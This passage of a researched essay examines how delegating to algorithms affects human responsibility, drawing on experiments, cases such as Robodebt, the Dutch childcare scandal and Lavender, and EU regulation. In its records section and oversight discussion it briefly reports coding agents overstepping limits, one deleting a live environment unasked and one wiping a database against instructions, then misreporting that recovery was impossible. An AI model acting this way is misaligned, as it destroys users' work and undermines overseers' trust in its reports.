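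Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman take this as a sign that people believe they can offload responsibility to an AI. But participants might also have formed that belief after making their choice, as some people seemed to in Hüholt and Szech's experiments. Either way, most of the relief would be unwarranted, because delivering a payment code has very little effect on how much the recipient gets.

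In Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictator game in Jena, by contrast, having a computer rather than a person as a partner had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on how dictators chose. But the researchers assigned the partners, so the group with a computer included many people who had little guilt to relieve or didn't see a computer as responsible. Tontrup and Sprigman let people choose whether to use the AI, which makes guilt relief easier to detect but also easier to confuse with a difference between those who chose it and those who didn't.

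People can also behave more selfishly when they have less influence over a machine. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, had people make choices that would help train an algorithm, and varied how much each person's choices affected it. People made more selfish choices when their choices had less effect. This looks like ordinary diffusion of responsibility, which the algorithm makes possible by combining data from many people. Part of it could be reasonable, because a selfish choice does less harm through the algorithm when it is a smaller part of the training data. The caseworkers whose past decisions trained the office's software might have been in this position without knowing it.

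### When delegation makes people kinder

Delegating to a machine can also improve how people behave. In a research programme designed for 3,200 participants, Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are comparing people who decide for themselves, people who must delegate to an AI, and people who may choose between the two. Those who delegate still control what the AI does, for example by setting its rules or writing its prompt. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Terrucha and Köbis work, has reported the first results, which cover four games. In the dictator game, people chose more generously when they delegated than when they played themselves.

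In the other three games, delegation reduced cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best choice as long as the other player cooperates too. In the Snowdrift Game, somebody has to do a job that benefits both players, and each prefers that the other do it.

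We wouldn't expect this from guilt relief alone. The recipient in a dictator game can't respond, so there is little reason to give except generosity, guilt or a wish to look decent. If delegating mainly reduced guilt, people should have given less in that game. In the other games, they may have cooperated less because they expected the other player to betray them. According to RC Trust, people in all four games were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. They seem to have been guided more by strategy than by conscience, although these are early results from a conference talk.

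They also seem to conflict with Tontrup and Sprigman, who found less generosity in a dictator game. Differences in design may explain the conflict. Terrucha and Köbis's participants had to specify how an agent would behave, which may have made them think about what was fair, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman's AI helped to deliver a payment. Testing this guess would require both arrangements in the same experiment.

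Earlier work on groups also found better behaviour. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group decide over several rounds how much to put into a shared account, and if the total falls short of a target, they may lose whatever they kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) found that people acted more prosocially when artificial agents played for them. In an earlier version, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants chose one of five agents: one that never contributed, two that always gave a fixed amount, and two that adjusted to what the others gave. The agents had letters for names, so the names didn't steer people towards the generous ones.

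Delegating may have helped because participants chose once, before the game began, and couldn't stop contributing out of annoyance at someone who wasn't paying. The manager's threshold could similarly protect families from a caseworker's bad mood. In a later study, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), people programmed their own agents. The Brussels university VUB summarises the result by saying that the technology can amplify social intentions but doesn't guarantee that the group succeeds.

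Behavior also depends on whether someone acts through a machine or deals with one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times more when dealing with a machine than with another person. In the benefits office, that finding would apply more to people who fill in online forms than to the staff.

### Telling the causes apart

No experiment here separates guilt relief, deniability and compliance all at once, but some comparisons get close to isolating one of them.

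| Comparison | Cause it tests | What else could explain a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting rolls yourself or writing exact rules | Guilt relief | Writing rules is a different task |
| Writing exact rules or setting a profit dial | Deniability | The dial is easier to use, and only one setting counts as honest |
| The same dial with different labels | Deniability | Blunt labels may tell people what the researchers disapprove of |
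| The same instructions given to people and to language models | Compliance | Very little |
| ChatGPT or an ordinary program delivering a payment | Guilt relief | ChatGPT is more interesting to use |

The evidence is strongest for compliance and fairly good for deniability. It is weakest for guilt relief, the cause that matters most to the view of moral comfort as an escape. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions in all four of their main studies and found no clear pattern. Tontrup and Sprigman infer relief from who used the AI and how much they gave. A more direct test would randomly assign people to give the same explicit order to a person, an AI or an ordinary program, and ask how guilty they felt before and after seeing the result.

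The stakes were also tiny. Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying about the die rolls, and the money came from a research budget. Larger sums would increase the temptation to lie, but usually also the harm and the guilt, so it's hard to predict whether people would lie more or less. The tax experiment is more realistic because cheating took money from a charity that participants strongly supported, but they still didn't risk an audit, a fine or their jobs.

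The die-roll task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare dodging and deceptive sales practices. But that research tested people who reported the rolls themselves, so it doesn't show that someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" would also dodge a fare.

Köbis and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They matched most of their samples to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who answer surveys for small payments may be unusually alert to chances to earn a few cents more. Online studies also attract automated and careless responses. For the tax experiment, the researchers recruited 993 participants to write instructions. They removed 41 as likely bots and 257 whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

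The caseworker, though, is tempted to skip a telephone call, not to lie for money. An experiment closer to her situation would pay people to work through a pile of files, with or without a score at the top of each, and would measure how often they checked the doubtful ones.

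## What happens in deployed systems

Several governments and companies have put staff in much the same position as the fictional caseworker, with far more at stake than a few cents. When things went badly enough, inquiries, courts and journalists tried to reconstruct who had decided what. They might have found evidence of comfort, where people felt relieved at the time because a machine was involved, or of excuse, where people blamed the system afterwards, whatever they had felt. Or they might have found an ordinary institutional failure that would have happened without a machine. These are easy to confuse, because someone who blames the software under questioning may have felt guilty all along.

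### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to pursue people who seemed to have earned more than they declared while on welfare. If the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office didn't match what a person had declared, the department told the person to go online and explain. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, if the person didn't reply, the software spread the pay evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt wherever the result was too high for the benefit the person had received.

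Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she was on benefits, but her employer listed the job as lasting all year. The software would spread her pay over 26 fortnights, at $500 each. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule), it would calculate that the department had overpaid her by $200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It would bill her for $2,600, though she owed nothing.

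Robodebt used a fixed rule, not AI. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, contrast it with machine learning and argue that its harms were predictable from the start. Matthias's responsibility gap depends on a machine that changes its own rules, so no one involved in Robodebt can use it as an excuse.

Officials had foreseen the problem. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be lawful. Officials at Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet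 committee in March 2015 included a promise that the department would not change how it assessed income.

The department changed how much its staff did several times, which makes Robodebt unusually useful for judging what the automation added.

| Starting | What staff did | What happened to averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2015 | Ran the reviews manually while the online system was under development | Its use rose dramatically |
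| July 2016 | Played no meaningful part in calculating debts or notifying people | The system applied it unless the person supplied acceptable evidence |
| February 2017 | Completed a manual step before a debt could rest on averaging | It still featured in about 52% to 66% of debts from mid-2017 |

People applied the unlawful rule before the online system existed and kept applying it after the department put a person back into the process. Murray and colleagues blame much of the harm on the removal of human judgement, but this history suggests that a human check did little good while the staff doing it had to follow the same rule.

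Automation still made Robodebt much bigger than the manual reviews before it. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each financial year, while the original plan for Robodebt covered 866,857 across three years, about 14 times as many for each year. Compliance officers had used legal powers to get information from employers, but under Robodebt recipients had to find their own payslips, sometimes from five years earlier. As in the die-roll experiments, the software carried out instructions that some people would have balked at.

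Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisor in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the Commonwealth over how it treated her. Blake alleges that when she objected to averaging in 2016, her team leader told her to carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service (Neilson, 2026, *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*). The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness.

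The Shepparton News reported evidence from a witness named Preston, who said she was dealing with more and more distressed staff. She said that when she told senior officers that recipients were distressed too, their mantra was "so sad, too bad". *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions from frontline workers who said they had known the debt recovery was illegal, and neither they nor Preston sounds comforted by the software.

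When criticism grew, officials and ministers mostly said that nothing had changed, and rarely blamed the computer. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, told her staff in January 2017 that the department was assessing income as it always had, which the Royal Commission later found to be false. Officials also described averaging as a "last resort" for when people hadn't supplied better information, which made recipients sound responsible for their own debts. The department called the 10% penalty it added to many debts a "recovery fee", a euphemism much like "maximize profit" on the die-roll dial.

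Later the excuses concerned colleagues. Campbell accepted that the Cabinet document was apt to mislead and called her failure to correct it an oversight. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, said officials had told him that averaging was an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected both explanations. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that very senior leaders repeatedly pointed to their peers, their own leaders and their junior staff. Others said they had been too busy to attend to the legal and ethical risks. All of these excuses, and agency laundering itself, are possible without a computer.

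The Australian government wound down the Robodebt scheme after its own Solicitor-General advised against income averaging in September 2019. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Code of conduct inquiries found 97 breaches by 12 people, but only the four still in the public service received sanctions, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions.

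The Royal Commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers at Social Services about the proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither for prosecution and found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

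Morrison was one of those four, and he welcomed the result in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, an article in Monash Lens, explains that the NACC thought he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. The article objects that ministers can escape responsibility for their policies by saying "I was not advised".

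Robodebt looks mainly like an institutional failure that automation made much larger. Few of the many excuses relied on the machine. Moral comfort is harder to rule out among senior officials. The code of conduct inquiries found that few of them had actively considered the ethics of the scheme, and that they too often treated following the rules as proof of behaving ethically. That could be moral comfort, but ambition or fear of a minister could produce the same behaviour.

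### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a system more like the caseworker's software. From 2013, a risk model scored applications for childcare benefit, and those with the highest scores went to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning and reports that the official received no explanation of why a score was high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator.

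After that, the tax authority applied a much simpler rule. If parents couldn't show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and was missing receipts for €200 could therefore owe €10,000. The authority thought the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019.

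Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that had arranged their childminders. In the best-known case, which affected about 300 families, the investigation started with the agency, not a risk score.

The people in charge could blame the law, the courts or a lack of information. Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister for social affairs, said he hadn't known that the authority was wrongly pursuing thousands of families. But some people inside the authority knew. In 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying that it had treated the 300 families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on it. As in Australia, officials had correct legal advice on file but went on collecting the money.

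A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), its December 2020 report, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and tax officials. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry found that the government, parliament and the courts had been blind to people and to the law, and warned that it could happen again. The state was still compensating parents in 2025.

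The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even without any software. The model influenced which parents officials examined and made non-Dutch parents more likely to come under suspicion. Staff also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud themselves, so the model wasn't the only source of discrimination.

An official who received a high score with no reasons attached was in almost exactly the caseworker's position, and may have assumed that the score reflected information they didn't have. But the parliamentary inquiries mainly examined who knew what and why nobody intervened, which doesn't show whether a high score made it easier to demand €10,000 from a family. The case therefore provides strong evidence of excuse and institutional failure, but none about comfort.

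### Nursing-home care and nH Predict

In the United States, a UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth used a tool named nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving the hospital. The tool compared each patient with many earlier ones. Case managers worked with the estimate, and the company could stop paying for a nursing home while the patient's own doctors still recommended it. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, down from 3%. Staff who departed from the predictions risked discipline.

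That month the families of two patients who had died sued the company. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fell and broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that the insurer stopped paying after a few weeks of therapy and that his family paid for about a year of care themselves.

UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and said its medical directors decide under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The patients say the machine made the decisions, while the company attributes them to people rather than blaming the machine.

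The company has a good reason to say so. Its insurance documents told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions, so admitting that an algorithm had made them could mean admitting a breach of contract. In February 2025 John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law took priority over them, but he let the claims about breach of contract and good faith continue. He did not rule on whether people or the algorithm had really made the decisions.

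A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process over the same period. The increase fits the patients' account, but it could also have happened because the insurer wanted to spend less and used whatever tools it had. American insurers were refusing to pay for care long before software could predict the length of a patient's stay.

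There is little sign of comfort here either. The staff in STAT's reporting described pressure, and losing discretion to a target isn't necessarily a relief. The loan officers who manipulated data to regain their influence over an AI system had a similar complaint. If a court accepts that people made every decision, the case managers could end up in a moral crumple zone, answerable for decisions that their employer had pushed them to copy from a screen.

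### Lavender

The clearest description of moral comfort comes from the Israeli army. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

By their account, commanders approved the system after a sample check suggested it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers said they often spent around 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They also said the army had permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant. People set that limit, and it would have been just as grave if analysts had drawn up the list by hand.

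The army disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Like UnitedHealth, it insisted that people made the decisions. The evidence against the army's account comes from journalism, not a court's findings, and the officers spoke anonymously.

One officer said, in words that the Guardian also published, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." No witness in the other three cases comes this close to describing moral comfort. But the officer had just explained that a statistical system seemed more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so part of the relief may have come from believing that revenge would influence the machine's output less than the decisions of the people around it. That belief might be right, but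 it wouldn't justify checking a target for only 20 seconds.

Another officer said that they added no value beyond a stamp of approval, and that the system saved a lot of time. The officer may have found this comforting, or may have been bitter about a job that no longer required any judgement. It is also hard to say how much would have happened without the software. Armies have accepted civilian deaths in every modern war, but analysts working by hand would have needed far longer to produce 37,000 names.

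### What people say when they might be blamed

The organisations in these cases seldom defended themselves by saying that the machine had decided. Alan Tudge, an Australian minister, had praised Robodebt as a "great example of the Government using technology", but his government later maintained that the system hadn't changed. The Israeli army and UnitedHealth both said that people were in charge. Some experiments suggest that people are more lenient towards someone who relied on an algorithm, so we might expect organisations to blame the machine. But unlike participants in a puzzle experiment, armies have to obey the laws of war and insurers have to honour their contracts. Where the law requires human judgement, saying that the computer decided comes close to admitting wrongdoing.

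Inquiries can also follow an arrangement over years, including how people built it, whereas participants in the experiments receive a dial that a researcher has already labelled. In Australia, officials spent months rewording a proposal so that colleagues wouldn't notice what it would do. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations as early as 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. Experiments in which strangers report die rolls could not have shown how an organisation deals with an employee who has such reservations.

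Witnesses at an inquiry have strong reasons to say they didn't know something and almost none to say they felt comfortable. An official who admitted that the software had eased her conscience would be admitting that she hadn't checked its work. The intelligence officer who did describe such comfort was anonymous. The lack of testimony about comfort at inquiries is therefore weak evidence that nobody felt any.

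The two Robodebt officials show how much the threat of punishment may matter. Wilson told the Royal Commission that she couldn't recall who had decided to withhold the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, but in the anti-corruption investigation she accepted that she had probably left it out herself. Withnell told the same investigation that he had written the amendments that made it look as if there would be no averaging, and that he had always known averaging was involved. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), prosecutors could have used the officials' answers to the Royal Commission, but the law bars them from using the answers given in the later investigation. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought that without those later answers, a reasonable doubt would remain about both officials.

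The legal protection may not be the only reason they said more, since by then the Royal Commission had already published a great deal about them. But to get candid answers, an inquiry may have to give up some of its power to punish the people who give them.

Even inquiries with thousands of documents can disagree about what someone intended. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was satisfied only that he had set out to mislead officials in the other department, because by the time the proposal reached Cabinet's committee, colleagues might have persuaded him that it needed no new legislation. Such inquiries are therefore unlikely to establish whether a machine made him feel less guilty.

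Experiments are much better at that, because researchers can question people within minutes of a decision and promise not to punish anyone for the answer. They can also study people who behaved well. The Robodebt submissions came largely from staff who were upset enough to write them, and colleagues who weren't troubled by the work had no reason to send one.

The same problem affects which cases come to light. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people, and it ended after years of work by recipients, lawyers and advocacy groups. An office that wrongly stops the payments of a few dozen families a year would probably never face an inquiry, particularly if most of those families gave up. Its caseworkers could be very comfortable with their decisions, but without an inquiry nobody would ask them about it.

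## What regulation could do

If most wrongly stopped payments never lead to an inquiry, a rule meant to protect families has to work without one. Lawmakers can require people to oversee the machine, make somebody pay for the harm, require records of who decided what, or forbid some kinds of delegation. Such laws can change what a caseworker is able to do, who answers for the result and how easily a family can find that person, though they can't make the caseworker feel guilty, and some of her relief may be justified.

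The European Union has tried all four kinds of rule. If the benefits office were in an EU city, its software would count as high-risk under the AI Act, which lists deciding who can receive or keep essential public benefits as a high-risk use.

| Rule | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Restricts decisions that a computer makes alone | Has applied since 2018 |
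| The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Require human oversight, logs and other safeguards | Will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems like the office's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software | Countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 |
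| AI Liability Directive | Would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused harm involving AI | The European Commission has withdrawn the proposal |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | Starts work on international rules | Countries have two years to develop a text |

The later dates for high-risk systems listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives public authorities even longer for systems they already have, until 2 August 2030, unless a system's design changes significantly. A department that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than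 two and a half years before these duties apply.

### Human oversight

Oversight rules are supposed to improve conduct by enabling a person to catch mistakes. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A caseworker using such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The supplier must also help her "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust the software too much. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

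The department has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who reprimands staff for overruling the software arguably hasn't given them authority. But neither article mentions time, and Article 26 leaves the department free to organise its own resources, so the department could argue that ninety seconds per file is a staffing decision.

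Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly named a cognitive bias. They criticise the article for requiring only awareness of the bias, and for placing that duty on the supplier when some of the causes lie in the workplace. An office could buy software that warns clearly about automation bias and still give its staff no time to act on the warning. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a caseworker relied too much on a score requires knowing what she should have decided, which is unknown for many decisions. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people use AI.

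Ben Green's criticism is more serious because it implies that oversight rules can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight they require. A government can nevertheless use the promise of a human check to justify a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check it. In the benefits office, the agency could point to the caseworker's role to justify using the software, then blame her for a wrong decision because she signed it.

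Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe a similar case at Amazon. In December 2025 the company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a live service. It deleted and rebuilt the whole environment without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company had a rule that two people must approve certain changes, but it was written for human engineers and never extended to the agent.

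Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its human checks work. The public would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the software. However, a public review could easily attract more vendors than benefit recipients.

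There is also a reply that keeps the individual overseer. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to the relevant facts
- self-control
- intentions that fit the role

They argue that someone who meets these conditions is morally responsible and has fitting intentions, and that this makes oversight effective. So the conditions that let the caseworker protect the family also make it fair to hold her responsible. She has some causal power, since she can refuse a stop. Her access to the facts is poor, because nobody has told her that the score ignores hardship. Her self-control probably suffers by the two-hundredth file, and a manager who rewards speed gives her a reason to care about the wrong thing. If the department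 won't fix these problems, it shouldn't present her as a safeguard.

An inspector could test how well staff catch errors, even though their intentions and self-control might be hard to judge. Suppose the department mixed 50 invented files with misleading scores into 5,000 real ones. If staff caught 45, their checks would have some value. If they caught 5, the department could no longer cite their signatures as protection. The test would also solve part of Laux and Ruschemeier's problem of proof, because whoever invented the files would know the right answers. It would work better for factual mistakes than for difficult judgements, and staff might learn to spot the fakes.

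Adding more overseers is less promising. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the second check disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could lead to someone being detained.

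### Liability

A family that has lost money needs to be repaid, whether or not the caseworker was paying attention. Liability rules determine who must repay the family, and they also give organisations a financial reason to take care.

Courts can sometimes do this with ordinary law. Jake Moffatt relied on wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani note that the case was unusually simple, with one identifiable victim, one clear cause and a tribunal able to hear it. The mother in the benefits case would face a manager, a supplier, a caseworker and a supervisor, and might not know that software was involved.

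The revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove that a manufacturer was at fault. Covington (2025) explains that it brings AI and other software into scope and covers psychological harm. The directive also gives claimants more access to evidence and makes defects easier to prove, through what Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* calls "claimant-friendly burden-of-proof presumptions".

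National governments have been slow to adopt the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. In June 2026, six months before the deadline, only about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament held its first reading in March, and A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives 9 December as the planned start date. Wolf Theiss describes progress as uneven in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) and expects countries to differ on procedure. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, so courts will take a while to clarify them.

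Even in a country that meets the deadline, the directive would do little for the mother. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so she couldn't use it to recover her benefits or the charges on her late rent. She might have a claim if the episode caused a medically recognised psychological condition, but normally against the software's manufacturer, not the office that stopped her money.

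The AI Liability Directive would have suited her better. It covered harm caused by somebody's fault, including the fault of an organisation using AI, and left national law to define which losses count. Courts could have ordered organisations to disclose evidence and presumed some of the causal links that victims find hard to prove. Without it, she must rely on an appeal against the decision and on whatever her country's law says about negligent public authorities.

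The main objection to liability is that it depends on people making claims. Suppose the office stops 1,000 payments a year and 50 of these stops are wrong, each costing a family $1,800. Calling every family first would cost $20 a call, or $20,000 in total, and prevent all $90,000 of harm. If only one wronged family in ten claims, the office pays out $9,000, so it saves money by not calling. With liability alone, the calls save the office money only if more than 22% of the wronged families claim. People who are behind on rent are poorly placed to start a legal case, and many may believe the office was right.

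A better rule could remove much of this dependence. Once the office discovers that it misread one family's irregular shifts, the law could require it to find other families with the same pattern and pay them without waiting for claims. The department would still pay from public funds, so the manager might not feel the cost personally. But the families would have their money without anyone having to deserve blame first, which avoids Danaher's worry about blaming the wrong person.

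### Records of who decided what

Regulation could require an office to record who judged what in each decision, so that people can trace what went wrong when it makes a mistake. If nobody knows what went wrong, the office can't search for similar mistakes.

The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, usually for at least six months. The benefits office's logs might record that the software produced a score of 87 on Tuesday and that the caseworker approved the stop eighty seconds later. They wouldn't show why the manager chose 80 as the threshold, or that the caseworker thought the score took hardship into account. Six months may also be too short. The mother's mistake came to light after six weeks, but Robodebt recipients had to find payslips up to five years old. A government that demands five-year-old records from families could reasonably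 keep its own logs for five years.

An organisation chart won't fill the gap either. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they have authority to decide, when they should intervene and where to refer a problem. Medsker and Virmani want logs that a system generates as it acts, because explanations produced later can be false. In 2025, a Replit coding agent wiped a customer's database despite instructions to leave it alone, then told the customer that it couldn't restore the data. The customer recovered it manually.

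The most useful record in the benefits office might be a short note from the day the manager set the threshold. It could read: "Set at 80 because staff can review 400 files a week. We expect one flagged family in five to be honest. Nobody has assessed hardship." Anyone who had to write the last sentence would have noticed the gap before a family lost its money. The AI Act may prompt similar records. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, including who is affected, what the risks are and how people will oversee it.

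Records may also be unreliable. Staff who fear punishment will write whatever protects them, and a caseworker can invent her reasons after the decision, as the judge in Wisconsin may have done.

The office could make this harder by asking her to record her own view before she sees the score. If she would have kept paying 40 of 100 families but stops paying 38 of those 40 once she sees the scores, the software is making most of these decisions. The office would have to mix in some files with low scores; otherwise she would know that every family in her queue had scored above 80. This would take time, so it might make sense only for a sample of files. Promising not to discipline staff for honest entries would also help, though a family that has lost its home may find that promise hard to accept.

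Judging by the hospital experiment, better records would probably expose the manager without doing much to protect the caseworker.

### Limits on what people may delegate

Some decisions may be too serious to leave to a machine, however well the office records them. Limits on delegation mainly regulate conduct, but they also ensure that an affected person has someone to question.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

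Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a department might avoid it by having a caseworker approve everything the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, an office whose staff approve 98 of every 100 proposed stops might not be able to rely on their signatures to avoid Article 22. National law could still authorise the arrangement, as long as it included safeguards.

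Article 22 of the GDPR also covers some systems that the AI Act leaves out. The Act isn't meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, as Robodebt did when it averaged people's income. In the EU, a scheme like that could fall outside the Act's oversight duties and still break Article 22.

Governments are considering a similar limit for weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the decision uses "elaborate". Most countries had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the decision needed consensus, and the United States and Russia were reluctant. The campaign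 group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". The conference president said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones countries can regulate.

Sparrow's argument would support a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. But that ban might not cover Lavender, because officers approved each target, sometimes in about 20 seconds. As with the word "solely" in Article 22, a government could comply by keeping a person in the process who has hardly any time to think.

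A limit can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If software makes fewer mistakes than tired officials, forbidding the office to rely on it means that more payments are wrongly stopped. Families may wait weeks for an official to approve what a computer could have approved in a second. A country at war could make a similar argument about a weapon that hit fewer civilians.

For benefits, the law can meet much of this objection by limiting particular actions. It could let the software restart or continue payments by itself but never stop them, so that unsupervised mistakes would cost the government money rather than leave families unable to pay rent. It could also forbid stopping any payment until someone had spoken to the family or seriously tried to. Neither rule would depend on how responsible the caseworker felt or how much she relied on the score. This approach wouldn't help with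 weapons, because an attack can't be reversed, and it needn't apply to ventilators, where Danaher's case for delegation is strongest.

### Newer proposals

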